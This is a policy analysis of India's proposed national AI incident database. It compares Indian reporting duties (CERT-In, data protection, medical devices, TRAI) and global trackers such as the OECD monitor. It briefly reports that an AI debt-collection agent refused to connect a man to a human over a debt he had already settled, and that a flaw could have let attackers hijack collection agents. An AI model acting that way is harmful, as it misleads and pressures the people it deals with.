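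CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) impose the broadest duty. Companies, government organisations, data centres, internet intermediaries and other service providers must report 20 listed types of incident within six hours of noticing one or being told about it.

The last item on the list is attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI and machine learning systems. If an intruder corrupts the training data of a bank's credit model, the bank has six hours to tell CERT-In. The AI system is the target in this item, but several other items would cover harm that an AI system causes. The "data leak" item does not require an attacker, so it would include a chatbot that repeats one customer's records to another. Cloning a director's voice to deceive an accountant would probably come under the item on identity theft, spoofing and phishing.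 The item on digital payments covers an "incident" as well as an attack, so a company might have to report an AI fraud filter that wrongly blocked thousands of payments.

The list has no item for an AI system that simply makes mistakes. If the X-ray tool in Nagpur misses tuberculosis after a bad update, nobody has attacked it and no data have leaked. CERT-In could not easily add such cases, because section 70B gives it functions "in the area of cyber security".

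CERT-In has much stronger powers to follow up a report than a voluntary database would. Organisations must keep logs of all their computer systems for 180 days, store them in India and hand them over when they report an incident. CERT-In can also order an organisation to supply more information, in a set format and by a set time. Organisations that fail to comply can be punished under the Information Technology Act. The logs would help an analyst trace an intruder, but they may not show why a model refused a loan, because CERT-In's directions do not specifically require a record of each AI decision.

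CERT-In introduced these rules partly because the information it needed for investigations was sometimes missing or hard to obtain. This should worry MeitY's committee, which expects organisations to volunteer information about AI failures.

The six-hour limit suits intrusions, where an early warning can protect other organisations, but it would work badly for bias. A lender may need months of data to establish that its model rejects too many women, and the hour when the lender noticed the problem would be hard to identify.

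CERT-In repeated the reporting duty in a 2026 blueprint on AI and cybersecurity, according to the legal analysis site Mondaq. The blueprint also recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI system. If organisations attached these lists to their incident reports, analysts could find other products built on the same faulty model or dataset.

### Personal data breaches

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires the "data fiduciary", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, to report a breach. Under the rules published in November 2025, that organisation must tell the Data Protection Board and each affected person without delay, and send the board a fuller account within 72 hours. The maximum penalty for failing to do so is ₹200 crore (2 billion rupees).

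The same rules postponed the duty by 18 months, to May 2027. Until it takes effect, a company that leaks its customers' data must tell CERT-In, but CERT-In's directions do not require it to tell the customers.

The duty will apply when an AI system exposes personal data, whether through an attack or by accident. It will not cover what an AI system concludes from data an organisation holds lawfully. If a bank's model uses accurate, properly collected records to refuse loans to people from certain villages, the bank may be discriminating, but it has no data breach to report.

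### Faults in medical software

India regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The Medical Devices Rules of 2017 require licensed manufacturers and importers to report any suspected unexpected serious adverse event to the licensing authority within 15 days of learning of it. A company that fails to report can lose its licence. Hospitals and patients can also report problems to the Materiovigilance Programme of India, the national scheme for monitoring device safety.

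These rules would cover part of the Nagpur case. If the delay in treatment seriously harmed a patient, the tool's maker would have to report it. The hospital could report the three missed cases voluntarily, and probably should, because the maker may not know about them. But the insurer used the same tool to screen applicants, and a healthy applicant wrongly marked as having tuberculosis loses an insurance policy, which is not a medical event. The licensing authority would therefore learn only about the failure at the hospital.

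A near miss is also outside the manufacturer's duty. If a radiologist catches the tool's mistake in time, no adverse event has occurred.

### Proposals for telecoms and banking

The telecoms regulator, TRAI, has come closest to imposing a duty specific to AI. According to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), it published draft guidelines on 30 October 2026 to apply the India AI Governance Guidelines consistently across the telecom sector, and accepted comments until 27 November. Telecom companies would have to report critical- and high-severity incidents, classify their AI systems by risk and approve them before use. Operators such as Reliance Jio and Bharti Airtel would also have to set up internal panels on AI (Kumar, *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, 2026).

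The draft would cover failures that CERT-In's directions miss. If an AI tool misconfigures a network and cuts off a city, the operator would probably have to report it even though nobody attacked the network. Much depends on how TRAI defines severity. A scale designed around network failures might never give a high rating to a customer-service bot that keeps disconnecting people with a particular accent, because each dropped call does little damage.

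TRAI would also make operators directly answerable for AI they buy from vendors, as Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) reports. This is a sensible way to stop an operator and its vendor from each waiting for the other to report. The operator would still need the vendor to explain what went wrong, but their contract can require this. Rules in banking, telecoms and insurance already call for vendor contracts that include incident reporting, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

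TRAI has yet to specify the most important detail, the deadline for reporting an incident, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. The EU's two-stage reports would suit telecoms, because an outage is obvious at once but its cause may take longer to identify.

In August 2025, the Reserve Bank's committee on AI, known as FREE-AI, recommended that financial regulators set up a dedicated system for reporting AI incidents. The committee wanted regulators to take a tolerant, good-faith approach so that firms would report early. Its conditions for tolerating first-time errors matter for the design of the national database. A bank would qualify for leniency only if it had proper safeguards, including incident reporting. It would remain liable for its customers' losses, and it could not expect leniency for repeated failures or gross negligence.

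The committee's approach is better than the vague promise in the Guidelines because a bank gains something specific by reporting, and customers keep their right to compensation. It resembles the waiver that American pilots get for reporting their mistakes to NASA. But it is only advice to regulators, and it would not cover a company or welfare department that no financial regulator supervises.

### The November 2026 audit guidelines

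CERT-In published guidelines on security audits of AI systems in early November 2026. They set out four tiers of risk, and the requirements for high-risk and critical systems apply equally to start-ups and large companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). The guidelines are stricter with small firms than MeitY's committee, which worried about burdening them.

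The guidelines do not state their legal basis, when they apply or what happens to organisations that ignore them, so they are a poor foundation for any new reporting duty. In practice, they may affect reporting through the 2022 directions. If an auditor finds signs that an intruder has tampered with a model, the organisation has noticed an incident and must tell CERT-In within six hours. The organisation has no such duty if the auditor finds that the model treats women unfairly.

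The table sets out the existing and proposed channels.

| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In's 2022 directions | Any of 20 types of cyber incident | 6 hours | CERT-In | Punishment under section 70B(7) of the IT Act |
| Data protection rules, due to apply from May 2027 | Personal data breach | Without delay, with details to the board in 72 hours | Data Protection Board and affected people | Up to ₹200 crore |
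| Medical Devices Rules | Suspected unexpected serious adverse event | 15 days | Licensing authority | Suspension or loss of licence |
| TRAI draft | Critical- or high-severity AI incident | Not yet set | TRAI | None while it remains a draft |
| FREE-AI recommendation | AI incident at a financial firm | None | Financial regulators | None |

### The CreditNirvana case

A recent security failure in debt collection shows how these channels fit together. CreditNirvana, owned by the Indian financial technology company Perfios, sells lenders a platform for collecting overdue loans and a call centre whose AI agents phone borrowers. Independent researcher Eaton Zveare found a serious flaw in each.

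Flaws in CreditNirvana, an AI debt collection platform, exposed 6.6 million accounts and about 315,000 call recordings, according to Bureau of AI's *AI debt collection platform CreditNirvana exposed 6.6 million accounts*. This entry in an online register of AI incidents draws on a report by WIRED. The data came from three prominent Indian financial firms that used the platform, and included credit reports, identity cards and legal documents. One flaw could also have let an attacker take over the AI agents and direct them at borrowers.

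*AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) gives the timeline. Zveare reported the flaws through CERT-In on 30 May 2026. CERT-In confirmed on 2 June that it would act, and the company fixed both flaws that day. On 26 October, CERT-In published a notice rating the severity of one flaw as high and the other as critical, and Zveare published the findings on 18 November. Neither Zveare nor WIRED reported that anyone else had used the flaws.

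The system worked quickly here, but it depended on an outsider who looked for flaws and chose to disclose what he found. The reporting duties would apply only afterwards, and mostly to the lenders.

CreditNirvana would probably have owed CERT-In a report, because Zveare had reached the data without authorisation, which is on CERT-In's list of incidents. "Data leak" is also on the list and seems to fit, though a flaw that nobody has used is not. CERT-In already knew about the flaws, so the logs would have been the most useful part of a report. Even so, they might not show whether anyone else got in, because the minimum 180 days of logs would reach back only to early December 2025, and Zveare believed the flaws could have been there for years, according to Bureau of AI.

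CreditNirvana's *Privacy Policy* describes the company as a data processor that acts on lenders' instructions. The company promises to notify the affected lender promptly after a breach and to help with any reports the lender owes to the Data Protection Board, borrowers and the Reserve Bank. The policy covers the company's debt-recovery service, so its contracts for the exposed software may differ. It does not define "promptly" in hours, although the lender cannot begin its own reports until it hears from CreditNirvana.

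| Recipient | Who would report | What the recipient would learn |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In | CreditNirvana and the lenders | The flaws, the affected systems and any signs of intrusion |
| Reserve Bank | The lenders | Which financial firms depended on the vendor and how they responded |
| Data Protection Board | The lenders, once the duty applies | What kinds of data the flaws exposed, and how many people they concerned |
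| Borrowers | The lenders, once the duty applies | That their own data were exposed |
| TRAI and the medical device authority | Nobody | Nothing |
| National AI incident database | Anyone willing | How the AI agents could have harmed borrowers, and who else uses them |

In June 2026, the data protection rules did not yet require the lenders to tell the board or borrowers about a breach, because that duty was not in force.

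The case may not belong in an AI incident database. Bureau of AI classifies it as an incident on the OECD's scale, but that seems wrong for most of the case, because two ordinary security mistakes exposed the recordings and the AI agents played no part.

An attacker who took over the agents could have had them phone thousands of borrowers and demand payment into another account. Nobody reported such an attack, so the database would list the possible takeover as an AI hazard. CERT-In's ratings describe how serious the flaw was as a computer security problem. A database entry could add what the agents had permission to do, whether a person could have stopped them, and which other companies run agents with the same powers. An analyst could then compare these agents with those used in insurance or telecoms.

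The database could also have informed buyers. On 6 October, four months after the repair and three weeks before CERT-In's notice, CreditNirvana (2026) announced a new set of AI products and said they could complete 60–70% of collection journeys without human intervention. A lender considering the products that week had no public record of the earlier flaws. Such a record would have given the lender good reason to ask how the company now controlled access to its agents, though not to reject the new products, since the company had fixed the flaws.

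In this case, the database would have added only modestly to what the other channels could provide. It would be far more useful for failures that don't involve security.

### A biased decision with no breach

Suppose a lender uses an AI agent to phone borrowers in Bihar. The agent understands standard Hindi but often misunderstands Bhojpuri. When Bhojpuri speakers ask for another month to pay, it records that they refused to pay and recommends sending a collector to their homes. The software is secure, and the lender holds the recordings lawfully.

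None of the duties above would require anyone to report this. CERT-In's list does not cover it, and the Data Protection Board would not have to be told, because nobody attacked the system and no data leaked. TRAI's proposal would not apply because the lender is not a telecom company, even though the agent works by phone. The FREE-AI committee's reporting system would be the natural place for the case if the Reserve Bank made that system compulsory.

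A borrower's complaint would be a poor substitute for an incident report. CreditNirvana passes complaints to the lender, which is solely responsible for resolving them. The lender might apologise and cancel the visit without checking whether the agent had misunderstood hundreds of other borrowers. The borrower can't tell the lender that language was the cause, because they know about only one call.

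Errors of this kind do happen. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that an AI debt collector pursued a man called Ben over a debt he had already settled. The agent at first refused to connect him to a person, and when he finally reached one, they confirmed that he owed nothing. The case involved no breach and, as far as the account shows, no bias. This is one anecdote, but AI debt collection is already a large business. Altur, a start-up that runs AI call centres, places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month. If a company made a serious mistake in 1% of that many calls, it would make about 25,000 serious mistakes a month.

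Automation also removes some of the people who might notice a recurring problem. A human caller who hears the same misunderstanding ten times in a morning may mention it to a supervisor. If AI agents complete most cases alone, the lender has to look for such patterns deliberately.

Government organisations have the same gap. CERT-In's directions apply to them, but in the invented Rajasthan case, the welfare department would not have to tell anyone that an app had wrongly stopped 43 pensions. If thieves had copied the same 43 people's photographs, the department would have had to report the theft within six hours, although losing the money is surely worse for the pensioners.

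This is the strongest argument for the national database. It also suggests that the government should concentrate on incidents other than security breaches, because organisations must already report those. A voluntary database that mostly collected more breach reports would not fill the main gap in reporting.

### Duplicate reports and a common form

For breaches, the risk is too many reports of the same event. In the CreditNirvana case, the vendor and its three customers could each have reported to CERT-In. Once the data protection duty applies, each customer might also report to the Reserve Bank and the Data Protection Board. That would make ten official reports about the same two flaws, not counting notices to borrowers. If all four companies also reported to the national database, the total would be fourteen.

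Some duplication is useful, because the vendor knows how the flaw arose and each lender knows which of its borrowers were affected. But duplicate reports cause problems if analysts count them as separate incidents, or if a small company spends the first day of an emergency entering the same facts into several forms.

A common form could reduce the work. The organisation would enter once the facts that every body needs, such as its name, the system involved, the time and a short description. It would then answer extra questions for each body, and the reporting system would send each body its own part. The list of AI cyber incidents in CeRAI's discussion paper could help decide which reports should also go to CERT-In.

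CERT-In needs a few facts within six hours, and the Data Protection Board will want a detailed account within 72 hours. The form should accommodate both deadlines by letting an organisation send a short notice first and complete the rest later under the same reference number. Vendors and customers could use the same number in their own reports, so that analysts would know all the reports describe one event.

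A more serious problem is that the reports have conflicting purposes. CERT-In can punish organisations that fail to comply, and the Data Protection Board will be able to impose large fines. The AI incident database is supposed to work without the threat of penalties. If a single form went to all three, a bank's frank account of its mistakes could become evidence against it, so the database would receive less information than it would from a separate form.

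The best solution is to share facts in one direction. CERT-In and the regulators could pass the basic details of AI-related reports to the database, but the database would not pass voluntary explanations back to them. Companies would not have to report a breach twice, and they could still explain a failure without giving that explanation to an enforcement agency. This would require a law protecting the voluntary explanations.

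CERT-In already has much of what is needed to coordinate reports across sectors. According to PIB, it runs a specialised response team for finance, CSIRT-Fin, and works with another for the power sector. These teams could forward reports involving AI to a national database, including a federated one. But they handle cyber incidents, so they would not report cases like the Bhojpuri calls.

The government could start counting AI incidents before it builds the database. CERT-In publishes and periodically updates its own reporting formats, so it could add a question asking whether an AI system caused the incident, was its target or was used by the attacker. Within a few months officials would have a rough count of AI-related breaches at almost no cost. They could not count biased decisions this way, because no organisation has to report them and so there is no form to amend.

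## How it differs from the OECD monitor and other trackers

No Indian rule requires anyone to report a biased AI decision, but a few such cases reach the public trackers that researchers and international bodies already run. Those trackers take most of their entries from the news. India's database would ask organisations and individuals to report incidents directly, so the cases it collects and misses would differ from theirs.

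The white paper treats the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) as a model of good practice. *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026) reports that the PSA's office wants the Indian database "adapted to fit India's sectoral realities and governance structures". This does not commit the office to covering as many events or sources as AIM does. Copying AIM closely would also be odd, because it is a program that scans news and so far accepts no submitted reports.

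### How the OECD's monitor works

The first phase of the OECD monitor, AIM, began in 2023. The OECD's *AI Incidents* explains that the project started with press reports because many other incidents never become public, and that the press probably covers only a small subset of incidents. On 6 December 2026, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how an entry gets there:

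1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". It passes on only the events that it has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning or facial recognition.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
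3. The same two models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of its three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It works from three articles in different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
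5. The software turns the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing entries with the most similar lists. The third model decides whether any of them describes the same event.

The software runs every day on events that are one to four days old. It adds new articles to an entry for up to four days after the event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. An entry's summary and details date from the day it was created, so they may not reflect what investigators discover afterwards.

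The OECD monitor's published method includes no human check of entries. The OECD says it does not independently verify the information and entries may contain errors. It introduced the current method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques, and is still relabelling earlier entries. The methodology also gives inconsistent figures for new incidents and hazards, with about 10 a day in one passage and 30 in another.

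For India, the first step is probably the most important. Suppose a Hindi newspaper in Rajasthan reports that "the machine" has stopped 43 pensions. Event Registry may not cover that newspaper, since AIM is meant to draw on "reputable international news outlets". Even if it does, it has to classify the story as one about AI, although the pensioners and the journalist may never have mentioned AI. Otherwise, the story never reaches the language models.

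Of AIM's 20 newest entries on 6 December, the models had labelled 12 as hazards. Three of these were warnings from prominent people: the head of MI6, Bill Gates, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Two separate entries described the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, and at least three more came from the same fear that AI will break encryption. In Taiwan, bank staff stopped an elderly man from sending money to a fraudster who had used AI-generated photos. AIM classed this as an incident, although the OECD's definition requires actual harm and the man lost nothing.

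Twenty entries are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show what an unchecked news feed can contain. If India's database worked this way, it could give a minister's speech about deepfakes the same standing as a stopped pension. AIM is better at measuring press attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses it for this, sorting reports into 14 themes and tracking how each theme's share of coverage changes.

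### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies much more on people. Anyone can submit an incident, including a near miss, and editors review it before publication. They number each incident and attach later reports about it. On 21 September 2026, the newest incident on the AIID's page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* was number 1697. By 24 November, the numbers had reached at least 1743, so the editors were adding roughly five incidents a week, fewer than AIM adds in a day.

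The slower method has some advantages. In September 2026 the editors added a 2022 case in which a Kansas police lieutenant used a licence-plate reader to monitor his estranged wife. AIM's four-day window would have closed years earlier. The editors also accept sources other than news, such as a California prosecutor's press release, and use words like "reportedly" and "allegedly" in titles when a claim is unproven.

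*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2024. The most active, Daniel Atherton, had submitted 149. A review of the database by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues lists him at the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs it. Having so few people submit so many of the entries has probably made them more consistent. But open submission has not brought in many regular contributors, so India should not expect a web form to do so either.

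Some entries in the database also contain hundreds of instances of the same harm, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

### AIAAIC, the MIT tracker and the specialist collections

The AIAAIC Repository has a wider scope, which includes job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. In September 2024 it held 1,009 incidents and 411 broader "issues", according to Agarwal and Nene. Like the AI Incident Database, it takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It keeps contributors' details private, and in 2024 only paying members could see its data on harms.

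The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents from the AI Incident Database by MIT's taxonomy of risks and charts the results. Because it collects no incidents of its own, it can't independently confirm a trend found in that database.

Automatic sorting could still be useful to India. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that uses language models to classify incident reports, and notes that such a tool can re-sort old records when a taxonomy changes. If Indian officials added a category for caste after two years, software could search the earlier records for cases that belonged in it, but it would find only those whose descriptions mentioned caste.

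Raju and Ravindran surveyed these four trackers and three more specialised ones. The Database of AI Litigation follows court cases, the AI Vulnerability Database records weaknesses in AI systems, and the MITRE ATLAS AI Incident Sharing Initiative shares anonymised incidents within a defined community. This makes the MITRE initiative the closest of the seven to the confidential reporting that MeitY's committee wants, although it is designed for experts.

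The survey found several limitations:

- The forms for MITRE ATLAS and the AI Vulnerability Database require technical knowledge that most of the public lacks.
- AIAAIC excludes some subjects, including geopolitics, legislation and other emerging technologies such as blockchain, so it can miss incidents that involve them.
- AIM's language models can mislabel incidents and misclassify risks and harms.
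- None of the seven can require AI companies to report, which leads to under-reporting.
- Each uses its own reporting process, so their results are hard to combine.
- None is designed for a particular sector, which makes it harder to assess risks specific to, say, banking or health.

The entries from early December support the point about AIM. The Guidelines would not compel companies to report incidents either. A federated database with a shared schema would address the last two points if the sector regulators take part.

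The table compares the trackers with the Indian plans. The IIT Madras paper has its own row because it goes much further than the official documents.

| System | Source of entries | Verification | Confidentiality | Legal power | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AIM | News articles | Language models; no human check in the published method | Little need, as the news is already public | None | Open website |
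| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly of press reports | Human editors | Submitters can stay anonymous | None | Open, with downloads |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions and media reports | Review before publication | Contributors' details are private | None | Open, except for data on harms (2024) |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | Relies on that database's editors | Same as that database | None | Open charts |
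| MITRE ATLAS sharing | Reports from a defined community | Not specified in the IIT Madras survey | Anonymised | None | Members of the community |
| White paper and Guidelines | Reports from organisations, regulators, researchers and individuals | No procedure | Promised to organisations that report | None so far | No rule |
| IIT Madras paper | Compulsory and voluntary reports, plus automated searches | Analysts and editors | Names removed before publication | Regulators could fine those responsible or shut systems down | Anonymised entries |

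### How well the trackers cover India

The clearest figure for India comes from AIAAIC, where Agarwal and Nene found that 21 of its 905 incidents in May 2024 were Indian, or 2.3%. The United States had 424, or 46.9%, and Britain had 59. Another 47 came under "Global" or "USA; Global", and some may have affected Indians too.

India has about a sixth of the world's people, though population is a crude guide to how many AI incidents to expect in a country. Low use of AI does not seem to explain the gap. Raju and Ravindran cite a consultancy's research, which ranks India first in the world for AI adoption, at 30%. Even if that figure is too high, it is hard to believe that the United States had twenty times as many incidents.

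The AI Incident Database had no field for country in 2024, so nobody could calculate a comparable share. Its page on the general public of India lists only some Indian cases, but it indicates what kinds of cases the database includes. Of 12 incidents linked to the page on 24 November 2026, 10 involved fake voices, images or videos. In one, a woman in Bengaluru allegedly lost ₹3.75 crore (about $425,000) after scammers used a deepfake of the spiritual leader Sadhguru to promote a fake investment platform.

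The other two involved ChatGPT. One was the alleged bomb-making guidance in the Red Fort case. According to the AI Incident Database's summary, the other concerned two patients in Hyderabad. A kidney-transplant recipient reportedly stopped taking prescribed medicines on a chatbot's suggestion, and the transplant failed. A man with diabetes allegedly fell seriously ill on a salt-free diet that a chatbot advised.

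None of the 12 concerned a pension, a food ration, a loan or a wrongful arrest. A celebrity deepfake that costs someone a fortune is obviously news, but a ration card that stops working usually isn't, even when the same software has stopped thousands of others.

AIM's coverage of India is harder to judge. Users can filter its entries by country, including India. The 20 newest entries on 6 December included events in Vietnam, Hungary and Brazil but none in India, though they covered only two days. In September 2026 the OECD search page offered language filters only for Arabic, English, French and German. AIM may still include news in Hindi or Tamil, but users could not filter for it.

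Researchers who work with the trackers generally agree that they favour news in English. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that people submit only a very small fraction of press-reported incidents to the AI Incident Database, almost all of them from English-language media. It adds that the press tends to report surprising or controversial incidents and may cover some harmed groups more than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) makes a similar point about a set of 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from AIM, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* does not estimate national shares, and neither paper measures how many Indian cases are missing.

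Cross-country research can have the same blind spot. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) analyses coverage of AI risks in six countries, including India, but samples only English-language articles. Such a study can show what worries readers of India's English-language papers, but not what a Bhojpuri speaker in Bihar has complained about to a local reporter.

*Key Findings*, the small personal project that looked specifically at India, lists 282 incidents, more than 13 times AIAAIC's figure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the personal project covers later years and may define an incident more loosely. The figure of 282 is also probably too low. *Research Methodology*, which appears to describe the same collection, presents its counts as a lower bound because they exclude incidents reported only in regional-language media and harms that state institutions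 never detected.

The trackers also cover sectors unevenly. Media, entertainment, sport and the arts accounted for 21.3% of AIAAIC's incidents in May 2024, and banking and financial services for 4.4%. In their paper on telecoms law, Agarwal and Nene attribute under-reporting in critical infrastructure partly to voluntary participation. A phone company has a strong incentive to describe an AI failure as a routine outage, and a journalist could rarely tell the difference.

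### What direct reports would add, and what they would miss

Direct reports could cover cases that no newspaper would learn about. The hypothetical hospital in Nagpur could report three missed cases of tuberculosis, and a radiologist could report a fourth that somebody caught in time. Both could give the software's version number, which a news story would almost never include. The hospital could also update its report when the vendor found the cause months later.

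In the data behind *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, every account of a harmed child comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from the child. India's database would accept reports from individuals, which could let victims speak for themselves. But if most reports came from companies and government departments, the database would only replace one kind of intermediary with another, and a welfare department is likely to be less sympathetic to a pensioner than a journalist would be.

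Slow harms would still be difficult to record. According to the same study, growing dependence on a chatbot, or gradual persuasion by one, rarely produces a single event that anyone can report. News trackers miss these harms, and so would a form that asks for the date of an incident. The form in the IIT Madras paper does let a reporter mark an event as ongoing. Officials could go further and accept reports of a pattern, such as a six-month rise in the number of teenagers a clinic treats for the same problem.

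News would still be the better source for deepfake frauds and for failures that a department wants to hide. Foreign news is also useful, because if a scanning tool fails in Brazil, Indian hospitals that use it would want to know before it fails in India. The Indian database therefore needs the automated searches that Raju and Ravindran propose, which would cover both news and the existing global trackers. Each record should show whether it began as a direct report or a press story, because the two need different checks.

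The history of the AI Incident Database suggests that India's database may receive few direct reports. McGregor, its founder, hoped from the start that companies and governments would collect incidents themselves and share them in a federated system. Eight years later, this has not happened as he hoped. He attributes companies' reluctance to legal risk, since a plaintiff's lawyers could use a candid written account of what went wrong against the company. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits pending.

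This argument is based on American litigation and may be weaker in India. McGregor also points out that many companies already collect user complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. An Indian regulator might learn more by asking companies for a summary of those than by asking them to declare that their products have harmed people.

He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents. Officials have decades of experience in sharing information about security flaws, and companies object less to this than to governments collecting evidence of harm, which is also evidence for lawsuits. The advice makes sense for a country starting from nothing, but less for India, where CERT-In already does this work.

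McGregor's political point is another reason to start with public bodies, as the January 2025 subcommittee wanted. The government can record its own departments' failures without any company's consent, and those failures are among the largest gaps in the trackers.

### Exchanging records with the OECD

India could share its records without copying AIM's method. The OECD lets countries adapt its common reporting framework to their own laws and policies. Indian records would need the framework's seven mandatory items in a compatible form. India could add its own fields, such as the ration scheme or the language involved, without sharing them.

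The main obstacle is that AIM cannot yet receive the records. As of 2 December 2026, the OECD was still developing an open submission process based on the common framework. It also plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. A published Reserve Bank order about a faulty credit model might eventually enter AIM this way, even if the original report stayed confidential.

Once a channel exists, an exchange could work in four steps:

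1. An Indian analyst verifies the report and removes anything classified or confidential, along with details that identify the reporter.
2. Software converts the remaining fields to the OECD's format and keeps the Indian reference number.
3. Someone searches AIM for press coverage of the same event and links the two records.
4. When India corrects or closes the case, it sends an update under the same number.

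The third step is needed because direct reports will often arrive late. A newspaper might describe the pension failure in September, and the welfare department might report it in November. AIM stops adding articles after four days, so without a link the failure would probably appear twice.

India would save trouble by designing its schema so that it can exchange records with other trackers. According to Agarwal and Nene, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC had only six fields in common in 2024: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. Comparing victims or sectors across the two collections would have required rereading the entries. An international standard for reporting AI incidents, ISO/IEC 25870, was in development when the IIT Madras paper appeared. If Indian officials followed that work, they might avoid converting their records twice.

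Importing records would be much easier. In 2024 the AI Incident Database offered weekly downloads of its contents, and AIAAIC was available as a spreadsheet. India could load the Indian cases from both before it received its first report, and analysts could use them to test the schema. Analysts would need to keep the source of these cases in mind, because they could make celebrity deepfakes look like India's main problem with AI.

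### Whether any other country has one

No other country appears to run a comparable national database. Mengesha and colleagues state that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required or encouraged reports of AI incidents. The EU has no single database either, because some reports go to national authorities and others to the AI Office, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

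China may be an exception to the statement about reporting. Raju and Ravindran list three sets of Chinese rules, on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, that require providers to report violations to the authorities and let citizens complain. A Chinese standards committee has also issued guidance on security incidents in generative AI services, with four levels of severity. The two accounts may differ because rule violations and incidents only partly overlap. For example, a chatbot can harm someone without breaking a rule. Raju and Ravindran do not mention a national database of the reports.

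Americans have proposed several national systems for reporting AI incidents. A plan published by the Federation of American Scientists would create a national reporting hub that used the OECD's definitions, at least at first. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports growing interest in a federal database. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome and lead officials to collect unnecessary information. In June 2026 members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that would define the many terms for AI failures and seek a way to establish federal reporting, which would be voluntary at first, according to McGregor.

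In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, suggested in 2024 that the technology ministry could create a pilot database. It wanted the ministry to ask regulators where the most worrying gaps were and start with the most urgent. India could do the same at little cost. A pilot limited to wrongful refusals of pensions and rations would cover cases that existing trackers seldom record and show how many departments report their failures when asked.

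## What the reports could be used for, and their limits

According to Askwiki, the PSA's office sees four uses for the incident reports: an India-specific risk taxonomy, the detection of trends and new threats, data-driven audits with targeted regulatory action, and better technical and legal controls. Each use needs different data, and the proposed reports would supply some of that data much better than the rest.

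MeitY's committee describes the use of reports as a single process, a "structured feedback loop" that would develop over time. Analysts would use the reports to study threats, helping policymakers identify emerging risks, understand patterns of harm and strengthen oversight. In the Nagpur case, an analyst might find that several hospitals' scanning tools had failed just after an update, and the health authorities might then require a test after every update. The committee's passage on the loop leaves out two steps needed to complete it: checking whether the new rule reduced the number of missed diagnoses, and telling the hospitals what their reports had achieved. The committee also says the process will build "a culture of accountability", which is ambitious given the promise that the database will not lead to penalties.

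### A taxonomy from Indian cases

Building the taxonomy is the easiest of the four uses, because analysts need detailed accounts of many kinds of harm but don't need to know how common each kind is. Ten good descriptions of ration cards that stopped working could justify a new category, even if thousands of similar cases went unreported. The main danger is that harms nobody reports would get no category.

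Raju and Ravindran want the ombudsman to audit the database periodically and use the results to update its taxonomies. A fixed taxonomy goes out of date. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a taxonomy of AI methods designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But if the categories change, analysts can't compare this year's figures with last year's. The database could keep each record's old label when it adds a new one.

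Analysts also have to apply the categories consistently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies, which volunteers and researchers had applied to 214 and 188 of them. People classifying the same incident disagreed even after several rounds of better definitions and examples, partly because their cultural and personal experience differed. In India, an analyst who has never faced caste discrimination may not recognise it in a report. The database's staff should have two people classify a sample of records independently, and should publish how often the two agree.

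### Trends and new threats

A single report can reveal a new threat, especially if it arrives before anyone gets hurt. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how the US nuclear regulator requires reports of many events that could precede an accident, including events that came nowhere near causing one. In 2024 a power company had to notify the regulator because a plant's secondary containment, a backup barrier against leaks, had not worked for eight hours. A hospital could likewise report that the alert for doubtful scans had been off all night, even if no patient was misdiagnosed.

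India's database would probably receive few reports like this. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A district welfare office will have to rely on people to notice problems even more than large technology companies do.

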